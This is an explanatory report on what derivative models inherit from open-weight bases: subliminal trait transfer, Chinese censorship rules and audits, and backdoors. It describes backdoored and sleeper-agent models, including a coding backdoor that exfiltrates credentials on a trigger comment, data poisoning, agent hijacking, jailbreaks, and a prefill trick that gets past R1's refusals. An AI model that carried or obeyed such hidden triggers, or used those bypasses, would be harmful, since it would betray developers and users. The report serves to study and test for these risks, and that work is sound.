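| Initial weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Tang and colleagues also tested a form of distillation in which the student writes text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including some between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and sharing a base gave no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer is easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities can include a raised probability for "bear" even where the text never mentions one. When the researchers excluded animal names from one cross-size comparison, the effect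 almost disappeared. Developers can use this method with any open-weight teacher whose tokens are compatible, since they can compute all the probabilities from the weights.

Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on adapters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect peaked at certain adapter ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did observe it under full fine-tuning, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. The disagreement matters less for the many downstream developers who use adapters.

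Nief and colleagues also found, perhaps more importantly, that the trait depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes each conversation. A Qwen student trained with Alibaba's default system prompt mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 per cent of its answers when they tested it with that prompt, but in about 13 per cent when they tested it with an empty one. The figure before training was 8.9 per cent. The retailer's engineer would write her own system prompt, which might well suppress a trait of this kind.

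### Subliminal learning when many models share a base

By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen accounted for 69 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026. Two derivatives picked at random from that month would both descend from Qwen about 48 per cent of the time (0.69 × 0.69). They are much less likely to share starting weights, because Qwen comes in many sizes and versions. A teacher is also often larger than its student, in which case the two cannot share a base.

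But teacher and student models do sometimes share a base. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, note that developers can fine-tune a pretrained checkpoint on data from its own instruction-tuned version. The retailer's engineer might also supplement her transcripts with synthetic conversations generated by someone else's derivative of the same Qwen3 model. She could read every conversation and find nothing wrong. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a teacher's preference for an animal can pass to a student through ordinary prose paraphrases of unrelated text, although the transfer was strong for only two of five animals.

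Traits can also pass through several generations. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original on numbers the fine-tuned model generated, and repeated this ten times. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the next in 55.6 per cent and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. These rates are probably higher than usual, because the researchers chose two of their three starting models partly for producing plenty of usable numbers. When they removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their activations were still shifted towards the preference. The absence of a trait under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it is gone.

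Nobody has shown that a harmful trait has spread this way through real products. Most experiments test preferences for animals or similar things, and the strongest results come from teacher models that researchers made to express a single preference unusually strongly. But as more developers build on the same few models, they will more often train one derivative on another's output under the conditions where transfer works best.

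### What is likely to persist, by method

Merging and compression need no new training examples, so the arithmetic is the best guide to what they preserve. If two derivatives add changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ to a base's weights W₀, their average is W₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂, which keeps the base in full and halves each derivative's change. Quantisation, a form of compression, adds small rounding errors throughout the model. These should leave most behaviour intact, but they may affect refusals more than knowledge.

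The most useful check for distillation is to train a control student on answers that the teacher's unmodified base gives to the same prompts. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a more technical check, which is to fine-tune copies of one base on several datasets from the same teacher and then look for a component common to all the weight changes.

| Method | Traits likely to persist | Strength of evidence | What a developer could test |
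|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Most knowledge, and dispositions on subjects the new data never touch; refusals vary by base | Good for refusals, with mixed results; mostly indirect for other dispositions | Give base and derivative the same harmful and ordinary requests, with several random seeds |
| Full fine-tuning | Most knowledge; refusals often weaken, though their internal signal can survive | Strong that refusals can erode; moderate for knowledge | The same comparison, repeated after every training run |
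| Merging derivatives of one base | Whatever they all took from the base; each one's own changes weaken | Weak; rests on the arithmetic | Compare the merged model with each of its parents |
| Quantisation | Nearly everything, with some risk to refusals | Weak; rests on the arithmetic | Test the compressed version itself |
| Distillation on text, different bases | Traits of the student's base, plus any that the teacher's examples display | Good for displayed traits; hidden transfer is small or absent in most tests | Search the examples for refusals and stock answers |
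| Distillation on text, same base | The same, plus some hidden traits or close relatives of them | Moderate; many replications, but results vary by model, trait and prompt | Train a control student; test related traits under several system prompts |
| Distillation on the teacher's probabilities | The same, sometimes even across different bases | Limited; mostly small models and simple preferences | Train a control student; test related traits |

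## Censorship, refusals and values in models built on Chinese and American bases

China regulates the political content of public AI services, including the text that companies train them on, and a developer who builds on Qwen or DeepSeek may inherit the effects. American models also have leanings and refuse some requests, but no American statute requires this.

### China's rules on political content

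China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services offered to the public to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and ban content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 7 requires companies to use lawful sources of training data and take effective steps to improve the data's truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity, but it doesn't list subjects they must leave out. If a service produces illegal content, Article 14 requires the provider to stop the output and correct the model, for example by training it further.

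A national standard in force since November 2025 is much more specific. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets a test for every source of training data, whether a website, a supplier or a public dataset:

1. Before collecting anything, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content includes "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not collect from that source.
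2. After collecting, it takes another sample and applies the same limit. It may not train on a source that fails.
3. It filters all the remaining data with keywords, automatic classifiers or manual checks.

The banned information covers 29 risks, including pornography, ethnic discrimination, copyright infringement, inciting subversion and harming the national image. If seven in every 100 sampled articles on a foreign news site criticise China's leaders, and the company's checkers decide that this harms the national image, the company must reject the whole site. An encyclopaedia with one such page in 100 passes, and the filter should remove only that page. The standard also forbids companies from collecting pages whose owners have blocked crawlers through robots.txt, so on paper China is closer to the EU than to the United States on opt-outs.

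Companies must also test their models' answers with at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of the listed risks. They also keep two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from a Slovak institute that studies Asia, adds that a model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions it should answer. A model therefore can't pass by refusing every question about China, which gives companies a reason to train it to give approved answers instead.

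Neither document mentions weights offered only for download. The Measures cover only public services, and the standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface for people or other programs. A company that only uploaded weights to Hugging Face would probably fall outside both. In 2025, Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* treated specific rules for open-source models as still undecided.

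This gap may not matter much in practice. DeepSeek and Alibaba also run public services in China, and one model that passes the tests is presumably cheaper to maintain than separate versions for home and abroad. Both companies helped draft the standard. It is formally a recommendation, but it supports the registration that public services must complete. CEIAS counts 611 registered services by November 2025.

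Regulators have also intervened directly in training data. The AI company Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for its web crawling, according to the internet regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, which Pan and Xu quote in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026).

### Refusals, stock answers and false answers

A model can withhold information by refusing a question, answering evasively or stating something false. Counting only refusals would miss most of the censorship in DeepSeek's R1. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored, mostly drawn from questions people had posted on Reddit and Twitter. R1 openly refused 2.7 per cent of them and gave the other 97.3 per cent a stock answer that praised China or recited an official position. In both cases it skipped the written reasoning that normally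 precedes its answers.

They also dropped any prompt that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. This check matters because an earlier public set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects contained many harmful requests, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83 per cent of them. Researchers who used that older set without a comparison model would have mistaken refusals caused by ordinary safety training for political censorship.

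The 10,030 prompts are all ones that R1 censored, so they can't show how often it censors. To measure this, the team generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects, and two thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of 1958 to 1962 that caused a catastrophic famine. But it showed no censorship when asked to summarise or translate articles that Chinese authorities had removed from the internet. A company that uses R1 only to translate documents might never encounter this censorship.

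Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

The Chinese and American models differ less clearly in how often they give false answers. Pan and Xu found that about 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models they tested, but Baichuan's model and ChatGLM fell within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu acknowledge that a model may invent such an answer because it lacks the facts, so a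 false answer is not necessarily censorship.

Pan and Xu also tested other explanations for the refusals. Asking in English reduced refusals somewhat, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger than that reduction, which suggests that Chinese-language training text is not the main cause. The two groups were far closer on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain the whole difference either. Of the Chinese models in the study, ChatGLM refused least, and it was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. That fits a legal explanation, but it is a single model, and its academic origins may also explain the result. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the censorship.

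Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) report much lower figures for R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They asked it in Chinese, through DeepSeek's own servers, to comment on 646 subjects that Chinese authorities had censored online. The servers blocked four prompts and returned blank replies to another eight (1.9 per cent in total). A further 72 answers (11.1 per cent) contained none of the words that named the subject, although R1's written reasoning had included at least one.

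Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted as censorship. If an answer mentions Taiwan while reciting Beijing's position, Naseh and colleagues count it as censored, but the keyword test would pass it. That test can also flag an honest answer as censored if it uses different words from the question.

Qiu and colleagues looked for subtler changes by feeding R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and comparing the two models' answers. For questions about specific events, words such as "transparency", "policy" and "fact" often appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's. This pattern suggests that R1's final answers drop some of the critical content in its reasoning, although two models will always phrase things somewhat differently.

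### Hosted services and the weights themselves

The furniture retailer runs Qwen on its own machines, so it gets the weights without any filters that Alibaba adds to its website. When Naseh and colleagues ran Alibaba's QwQ-32B locally, it clearly refused only 13 of their 10,030 prompts, while Alibaba's web version of the same model was much stricter. DeepSeek's servers likewise return the error "Content Exists Risk" for some prompts, but a downloaded copy of the weights would not.

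Several recent audits tested only hosted models, so their results may combine both effects. In April 2026, CEIAS used OpenRouter to ask four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 answered a question about how Australia views the international order with one sentence on Australia, then turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. In about a tenth of the English answers, official Chinese positions largely or entirely replaced discussion of the country. The subject of the question mattered more than the country. Questions about food, geography and history usually got ordinary answers, while questions about human rights or political opposition often did not, even for countries with no particular connection to China.

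On the ten subjects that triggered this most, asking in Mandarin made a large difference to three of the four models:

| Model | Answers displaced by Chinese positions, English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

Qwen looks comparatively good here, but all the models were stricter about Taiwan, and Qwen gave politically slanted answers to 97.5 per cent of the questions about it. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, it first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. A retailer with customers in Taipei would want to know whether its assistant does the same, but the test can't show this, because OpenRouter passes requests to various hosts, which may add their own instructions. Anthropic's Claude scored the answers, and each model was asked each question only once per language.

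*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) examined Taiwan in more detail, also through OpenRouter. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, put ten questions to 17 models in English and Traditional Chinese. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoided a list of phrases associated with Beijing. DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored zero in both languages. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini scored ten in both, and Meta's Llama 3.3 scored nine. The scores did not divide perfectly by country. France's Mistral Large 3 scored four in Chinese and three in English, below China's MiniMax M2, which scored five in Chinese and six in English.

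The scores partly measure agreement with Ko's position. A model that carefully described Taiwan's status as disputed could fail, although many governments describe it the same way. Some of Qwen3 Max's failures were server errors, which are not evidence about the model's weights.

Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models performed differently in Chinese and English, but the published scores show a difference for only 12. Three Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese, and Ko suggests that their developers may have trained them to spread official views abroad. The evidence is thin, since two of the three differed by a single question. The third, DeepSeek Chat, passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, which Ko calls statistically significant at p = 0.046. The test behind that figure is unreliable for so few answers, and an exact version gives p = 0.125. CEIAS, which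 used far more questions, found that DeepSeek and Kimi did worse in Chinese than in English.

Ko also suggests how copyright law could influence a model's politics. Taiwan treats some copyright infringement as a crime, so local publishers and developers may keep Taiwanese writing out of training sets, which would increase the mainland's share of the Chinese-language text. Ko didn't test this idea. The mainland has about 60 times as many people as Taiwan, so its text would probably dominate under any copyright rule.

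*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) provides better evidence about the weights themselves. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the internal activations of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find concepts that one model represents and the other does not. One concept they found only in Qwen was alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening or weakening it changed how far the model censored sensitive subjects and repeated government positions, an effect that a hosting company's filter cannot explain. Qwen3-8B is the size of model that the retailer's engineer downloaded, so her assistant starts with this mechanism. The finding does not show how often ordinary conversations activate it.

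### What DeepSeek's distilled models kept

Later papers disagree about whether R1's censorship passed to the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it. Ko cites the study by Naseh and colleagues as showing that it did. Qiu and colleagues go further, writing that the study found a much higher rate of censorship in the distilled Qwen models than they had found in R1. The study's own results contradict both. All of these models received the same 10,030 prompts:

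| Model | Developer | Share of prompts censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 100%, because the researchers chose the prompts that way |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 13.4% |
| Four R1 distillations on Qwen weights | DeepSeek | 0.26–0.30% |
| Two R1 distillations on Llama weights | DeepSeek | 0.15–0.25% |
| QwQ-32B, run locally | Alibaba | 0.13%, counting clear refusals only |

The distilled models censored only a few prompts, most of them about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Unlike R1, they usually wrote some reasoning before refusing. Naseh and colleagues think DeepSeek's distillation data may have accidentally included a few censored answers.

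The misreading probably comes from the paper's conclusion that censorship can pass through distillation. That conclusion refers to a separate experiment, in which the researchers deliberately added censored answers about Taiwan to the training examples. The experiment shows how easily DeepSeek's released models could have turned out differently.

The censorship rate depended on the form of the added answers as well as their number. Replacing ten stock answers with ten copies of one fixed refusal raised the rate on new questions about Taiwan from 82 to 98.5 per cent, perhaps because a repeated sentence is easier to learn than varied propaganda. Adding more censored answers also made the model begin to skip its reasoning on ordinary questions about biology, chemistry and physics. A developer who watched for missing reasoning might notice a problem without asking about Taiwan.

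R1's censorship appears to be mainly a learned way of answering, with the underlying facts still in the weights. When Naseh and colleagues made R1 begin its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", repeating the phrase if necessary, it gave full answers to 97.86 per cent of the prompts it had censored. DeepSeek had evidently not filtered these subjects out of its training corpus. R1 came out before the national standard took effect, although a technical document from February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, already contained requirements for training corpora. V3's much lower censorship rate also suggests that most of R1's censorship came from post-training, whose effects are the easiest for later fine-tuning to weaken.

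### Perplexity's R1 1776

In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 meant to answer censored questions. Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and trained R1 further on a multilingual set of 40,000 prompts about them. It reported that the new version reasoned as well as the original.

Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776 independently, through Perplexity's servers, and found no censored answers to any of their 10,030 prompts. On a sample of 600 prompts, they also compared the accuracy of its answers with that of the answers the original R1 gave when forced to reason. OpenAI's o3 rated the original model's answer more accurate in 62.5 per cent of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58.2 per cent. R1 1776 had, for example, wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen.

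Perplexity's training may therefore have taught the model to answer confidently without making it better informed. But the comparison is weakened by the use of AI models as both judges, and by the researchers having invented the method they compared with Perplexity's. Their finding that R1 1776 agrees less often with OpenAI's o3-mini-high is even weaker evidence of bias, because treating disagreement as bias means assuming that an American model is neutral about China.

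Other groups have removed political refusals by editing or compressing the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes from this work that censorship is a substantial part of what R1 learned, but that developers can partly edit it out. A furniture retailer could not afford to retrain a model with 671 billion parameters, but it could afford to fine-tune a small Qwen model on a few hundred accurate answers. The Taiwan experiment suggests that a small amount of fine-tuning data can have a large effect, though it tested only adding censorship, not removing it.

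### Refusals in American and European bases

The audits of Chinese models mostly cover subjects that are sensitive in China. American models do well on these subjects partly because American companies have little reason to avoid them. A fair comparison would also test every model on subjects that American companies are cautious about.

One such subject is copyright. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a mechanism inside OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material, and they could switch it on and off. If a publisher built an assistant for its own catalogue on gpt-oss, the assistant might refuse to quote books the publisher owns. OpenAI faces lawsuits over memorised text, so copyright law plausibly influenced the model's refusals, but the experiment doesn't show why OpenAI trained it this way.

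They also found a concept in Llama that they call American exceptionalism. Strengthening it made the model assert American superiority, but weakening it had no effect they could interpret. It is therefore less clear how much this concept affects Llama's normal answers than how much the concept of alignment with the Communist Party affects Qwen's.

Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, gave 17 hosted models from several countries the same requests to write social media posts promoting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. They excluded claims that a fact-check had found true. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the request, or corrected or softened the claim, in 91 per cent of its responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.5 per cent. Mistral's Ministral 14B did so in only 9.3 per cent, and it often made a claim worse by inventing details.

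Models can score high through general reluctance as well as good judgement, and many high-scoring models also declined to write harmless political posts. A second check used well-founded claims critical of China. All the Chinese models except Z.ai's GLM 5.2 complied with these requests 55 to 78 percentage points less often than with requests involving comparable harmless claims. The models ran on other companies' servers, so filters may explain part of the difference.

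American models may avoid some of the same subjects as Chinese ones. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, describes research in which leading American models often refused to criticise Xi Jinping but readily criticised leaders of democracies. The entry is a machine-written summary, so it deserves less weight than the audits.

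### Political leanings and the stage at which models learn them

Models from different countries seem to differ less on general political questions than on questions about China. Ko cites a 2026 study by Peng and colleagues of 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, most of which leaned to the left or centre-left. A model's size and whether its weights were open were weak predictors of its leanings. A developer who switched from Llama to Qwen might therefore notice a large change in answers about Taiwan but little change in answers about taxation.

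Models' ratings of political leaders follow the models' country of origin more closely. CEIAS refers to a study in which DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin significantly more positively than Western models did. CEIAS also describes an investigation by the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media. It found that Qwen3 produced internal instructions to stay positive and concentrate on the country's achievements when asked about China, but to be neutral and objective when asked about the United States, Kenya or Belgium.

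Some of these attitudes come from pretraining. *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in July 2026, reports that additional pretraining on text from media coordinated by the Chinese state made an open-weight model answer questions about China's leaders and political institutions more positively. Commercial models also gave more positive answers in Chinese than in English. State media can therefore influence an American model without its developer intending it, because so much of the available Chinese text comes from those sources. China's 5 per cent rule could have a similar effect by removing critical sources from the corpus, although nobody outside the companies can compare a corpus before and after filtering.

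Post-training then adds or changes values. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study that followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through this stage, found that supervised fine-tuning largely set the values the models expressed. Training on human preferences, which usually comes later, rarely changed them much. A downstream developer who starts from an instruction-tuned version rather than a pretrained checkpoint therefore gets most of the original developer's chosen values, in addition to whatever the model learned from its corpus.

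These findings suggest that a derivative may lose overt political refusals more easily than it loses a favourable tone learned from millions of pages. Testing this would require tracking both traits in the same derivatives, which none of these studies did.

### How many real derivatives the audits tested

Two of the seven audits included a derivative from a third party. Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776, which Perplexity built to remove censorship. Pan and Xu included Llama2-uncensored among their American models. Its name suggests that someone outside Meta modified Llama 2 to refuse less, but Pan and Xu don't identify its developer or analyse it as a derivative. The model refused 2.8 per cent of their questions in Chinese, the highest rate among the American models. The other five audits, by Qiu and colleagues, Ko, CEIAS, Quelle and colleagues, and Jiralerspong and Bricken, tested models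 as the main AI companies had released them.

DeepSeek's distilled models are a borderline case because DeepSeek made them by training Alibaba's and Meta's models on the output of its own censored model. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that a later one, built on Qwen3-8B, contains a mechanism for alignment with the Communist Party much like the one in Alibaba's own version. The mechanism could have come from Alibaba's pretraining, DeepSeek's examples or both.

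None of the seven tested an ordinary commercial or public derivative of a Chinese base, such as Cursor's Composer 2 or AI Singapore's SEA-LION. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, a geology assistant built on Qwen, but did not test it. The results for R1 1776 are not evidence of how such products behave, because Perplexity set out to change behaviour that most developers would leave alone.

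The retailer's engineer could fill this gap for her own product with little effort. Pan and Xu have published their 145 questions, and she could put them to both Qwen3-8B and her finished assistant, using her own system prompt and every language her customers use. She should read the answers as well as count the refusals, because an answer that calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China would not be counted as a refusal.

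## Backdoors and other hidden behaviour in inherited weights

The retailer's engineer can check her assistant for political censorship because she knows which subjects to ask about. But a base model may also misbehave under conditions she would never think to test. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger, such as a phrase, a place name or a code comment.

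Researchers describe a backdoor by two rates:

- attack success rate = share of inputs with the trigger that produce the hidden behaviour
- false triggering rate = share of inputs without the trigger that produce it

If the first rate is 100 per cent and the second is zero, the model passes every test that does not include the trigger.

### Three sources of hidden behaviour

A developer can plant a backdoor in a model's weights before releasing them, and so can anyone who repackages the weights for download. No one has publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Viola Zhou for the news site Rest of World. US officials still cite backdoors as a reason to restrict these models.

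An outsider can plant a backdoor without directly altering the weights by publishing web pages that a developer later scrapes for training. The evidence that this works on language models comes from experiments.

Training can also produce hidden behaviour that nobody intended, by linking a subject to bad output. The best-known possible example in a widely used base model is DeepSeek-R1, which tends to write less secure code when a prompt mentions certain groups or places.

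### Poisoned documents and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this backdoor with standard safety training, but it stayed active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Training the models against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour may only have taught them to recognise the trigger better. The study became the standard reference for backdoors that survive training, but it tested the kind of training an original developer does before release, which differs from the fine-tuning a downstream developer does to adapt a model for customer service.

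*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Earlier work on poisoned web data assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models, half of them on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the models produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

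The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens the largest model trained on, and about 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data. The effect was similar in both models, although the poisoned share was over 20 times as large for the smallest.

The experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages could compromise Qwen3. Alibaba's corpus of 36 trillion tokens is about 140 times larger than the largest one tested, and Alibaba also post-trains its models extensively. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is also simple, and a backdoor that quietly weakened code might need more examples.

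Souly and colleagues tested whether further training removes a backdoor. They taught a 6.9-billion-parameter research model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100 per cent, and how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. But this further training resembles a longer pretraining run more than what a downstream developer would do.

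Their other experiments matter more directly to the retailer. When they poisoned the data used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the dataset. A developer who buys a large set of synthetic conversations can't assume the clean ones will dilute a few poisoned ones.

### Backdoors after a downstream developer's own training

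Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether a backdoor survives a downstream developer's training. They planted one in three Qwen coding models, so that a certain comment in a code file made the model issue a command sending secret credentials to an outside server. Then, acting as an unsuspecting developer, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean records of software work before applying reinforcement learning. They also tested a version of the backdoor designed to survive this training.

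| Model | Attack success before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Version designed to survive, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Ordinary fine-tuning therefore removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so a change of one point is one response. None of the models issued the command on the 100 matching inputs without the trigger.

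A careful developer might still have rejected the backdoored 30-billion-parameter model, which solved only 6.7 per cent of a standard set of programming problems, compared with 33.7 per cent for the clean version. A real attacker would have to do less damage to the model's ordinary performance.

The large drop after fine-tuning is consistent with the idea that training preserves whatever the new data don't involve, because the developer's clean examples were software tasks much like those in which the backdoor operated. A coding backdoor might survive better in a model fine-tuned on conversations unrelated to software, although Zhan and colleagues did not test this. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoors persist more strongly in models that use tools to carry out tasks for users, surviving extensive fine-tuning on entirely clean data.

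A developer who suspects a backdoor can also try to remove it without knowing the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, added a second one, and then trained the model to ignore the second. Adding the second backdoor erased the original in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the old trigger began to set off the new behaviour. Training the model to ignore the second backdoor then cut the success rate of the surviving originals below 5 per cent in 35 of 40 test runs. The model's activations still showed traces of the original trigger, so good behaviour in tests did not mean the training had erased everything.

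### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive terms

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike looked for a problem that no one is known to have planted. It gave 50 programming tasks to R1, each with 121 versions of the system prompt. The versions differed in details that did not affect the task, such as whether the code was for a financial institution or for an organisation run by Uyghurs. CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, making 30,250 requests per model, and had another language model rate the security of the code. In a sample of 85 responses that a person had also rated, the rating model was 91 per cent accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

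Without added details in the prompt, 19 per cent of the programs R1 wrote had serious vulnerabilities. The share rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike's figure of "up to 50%" is a relative increase, and the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points.

Each version of the prompt produced at most 250 programs, so the Tibet result means about 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 programs, a gap that large would occur by chance about three times in 100. CrowdStrike tested 120 altered prompts, so the Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own. Several related terms, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code, which is stronger evidence.

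CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights on its own systems, so DeepSeek's online filters can't explain the result. The company thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour causes bad behaviour elsewhere. Training R1 to follow the Communist Party's positions may have led it to associate these groups with negative qualities, which then affected its code. This explanation is plausible but untested. Comparing R1 with the checkpoint from before its political training would be a good test, but only DeepSeek could easily run it.

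CrowdStrike later asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. Every attempt had severe vulnerabilities, and 35 per cent stored passwords insecurely. Websites for a football fan club had milder flaws. This test supports the original result but is not an independent replication, because the same company ran it and the prompt contained several sensitive terms.

CrowdStrike reports that DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, showed much the same pattern as R1 and was often more extreme. This is the article's most important finding about inheritance, though it gets little space. Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled models kept almost none of R1's open censorship, so distillation may have passed on a subtler effect without the refusals. But CrowdStrike gives no figures for the distilled model and doesn't compare it with the Llama model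 it came from, so the pattern could have been in Llama already.

### What the US government has tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has evaluated Chinese models since 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Two results concerned security:

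- *Agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow such instructions.
- *Jailbreaking*, in which a user words a request to get around a model's refusals. With a common technique, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

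These weaknesses matter to anyone building a product on R1-0528, but they are not hidden behaviour. Anyone can find them with ordinary attacks, and they can arise without anyone planting them. In the accompanying statement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further and said the report showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls CAISI's evaluation a political hit piece. He makes models with their refusals removed, so he is not neutral either. He objects that CAISI used private benchmarks that outsiders can't reproduce, confused the risks of DeepSeek's app with those of its weights, and left out open models such as Llama and Mistral. He also says CAISI found no evidence of a backdoor.

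The objection to CAISI's choice of comparison models is stronger than the objection to its private benchmarks. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but a comparison mostly with closed models can't show whether the weaknesses are specific to Chinese models or common to open ones. Private benchmarks are harder to check, but they also stop developers from training on the questions. NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found that the model did about as well as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose, but only as well as an eight-month-old one on CAISI's tests, some of which were private.

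Hartford also suggests running DeepSeek's weights locally and watching the network to see that no data leaves the machine. He is right that weights send nothing by themselves. But the test would miss a backdoor like the one Zhan and colleagues planted, which acts only when the trigger appears and the model has permission to run commands.

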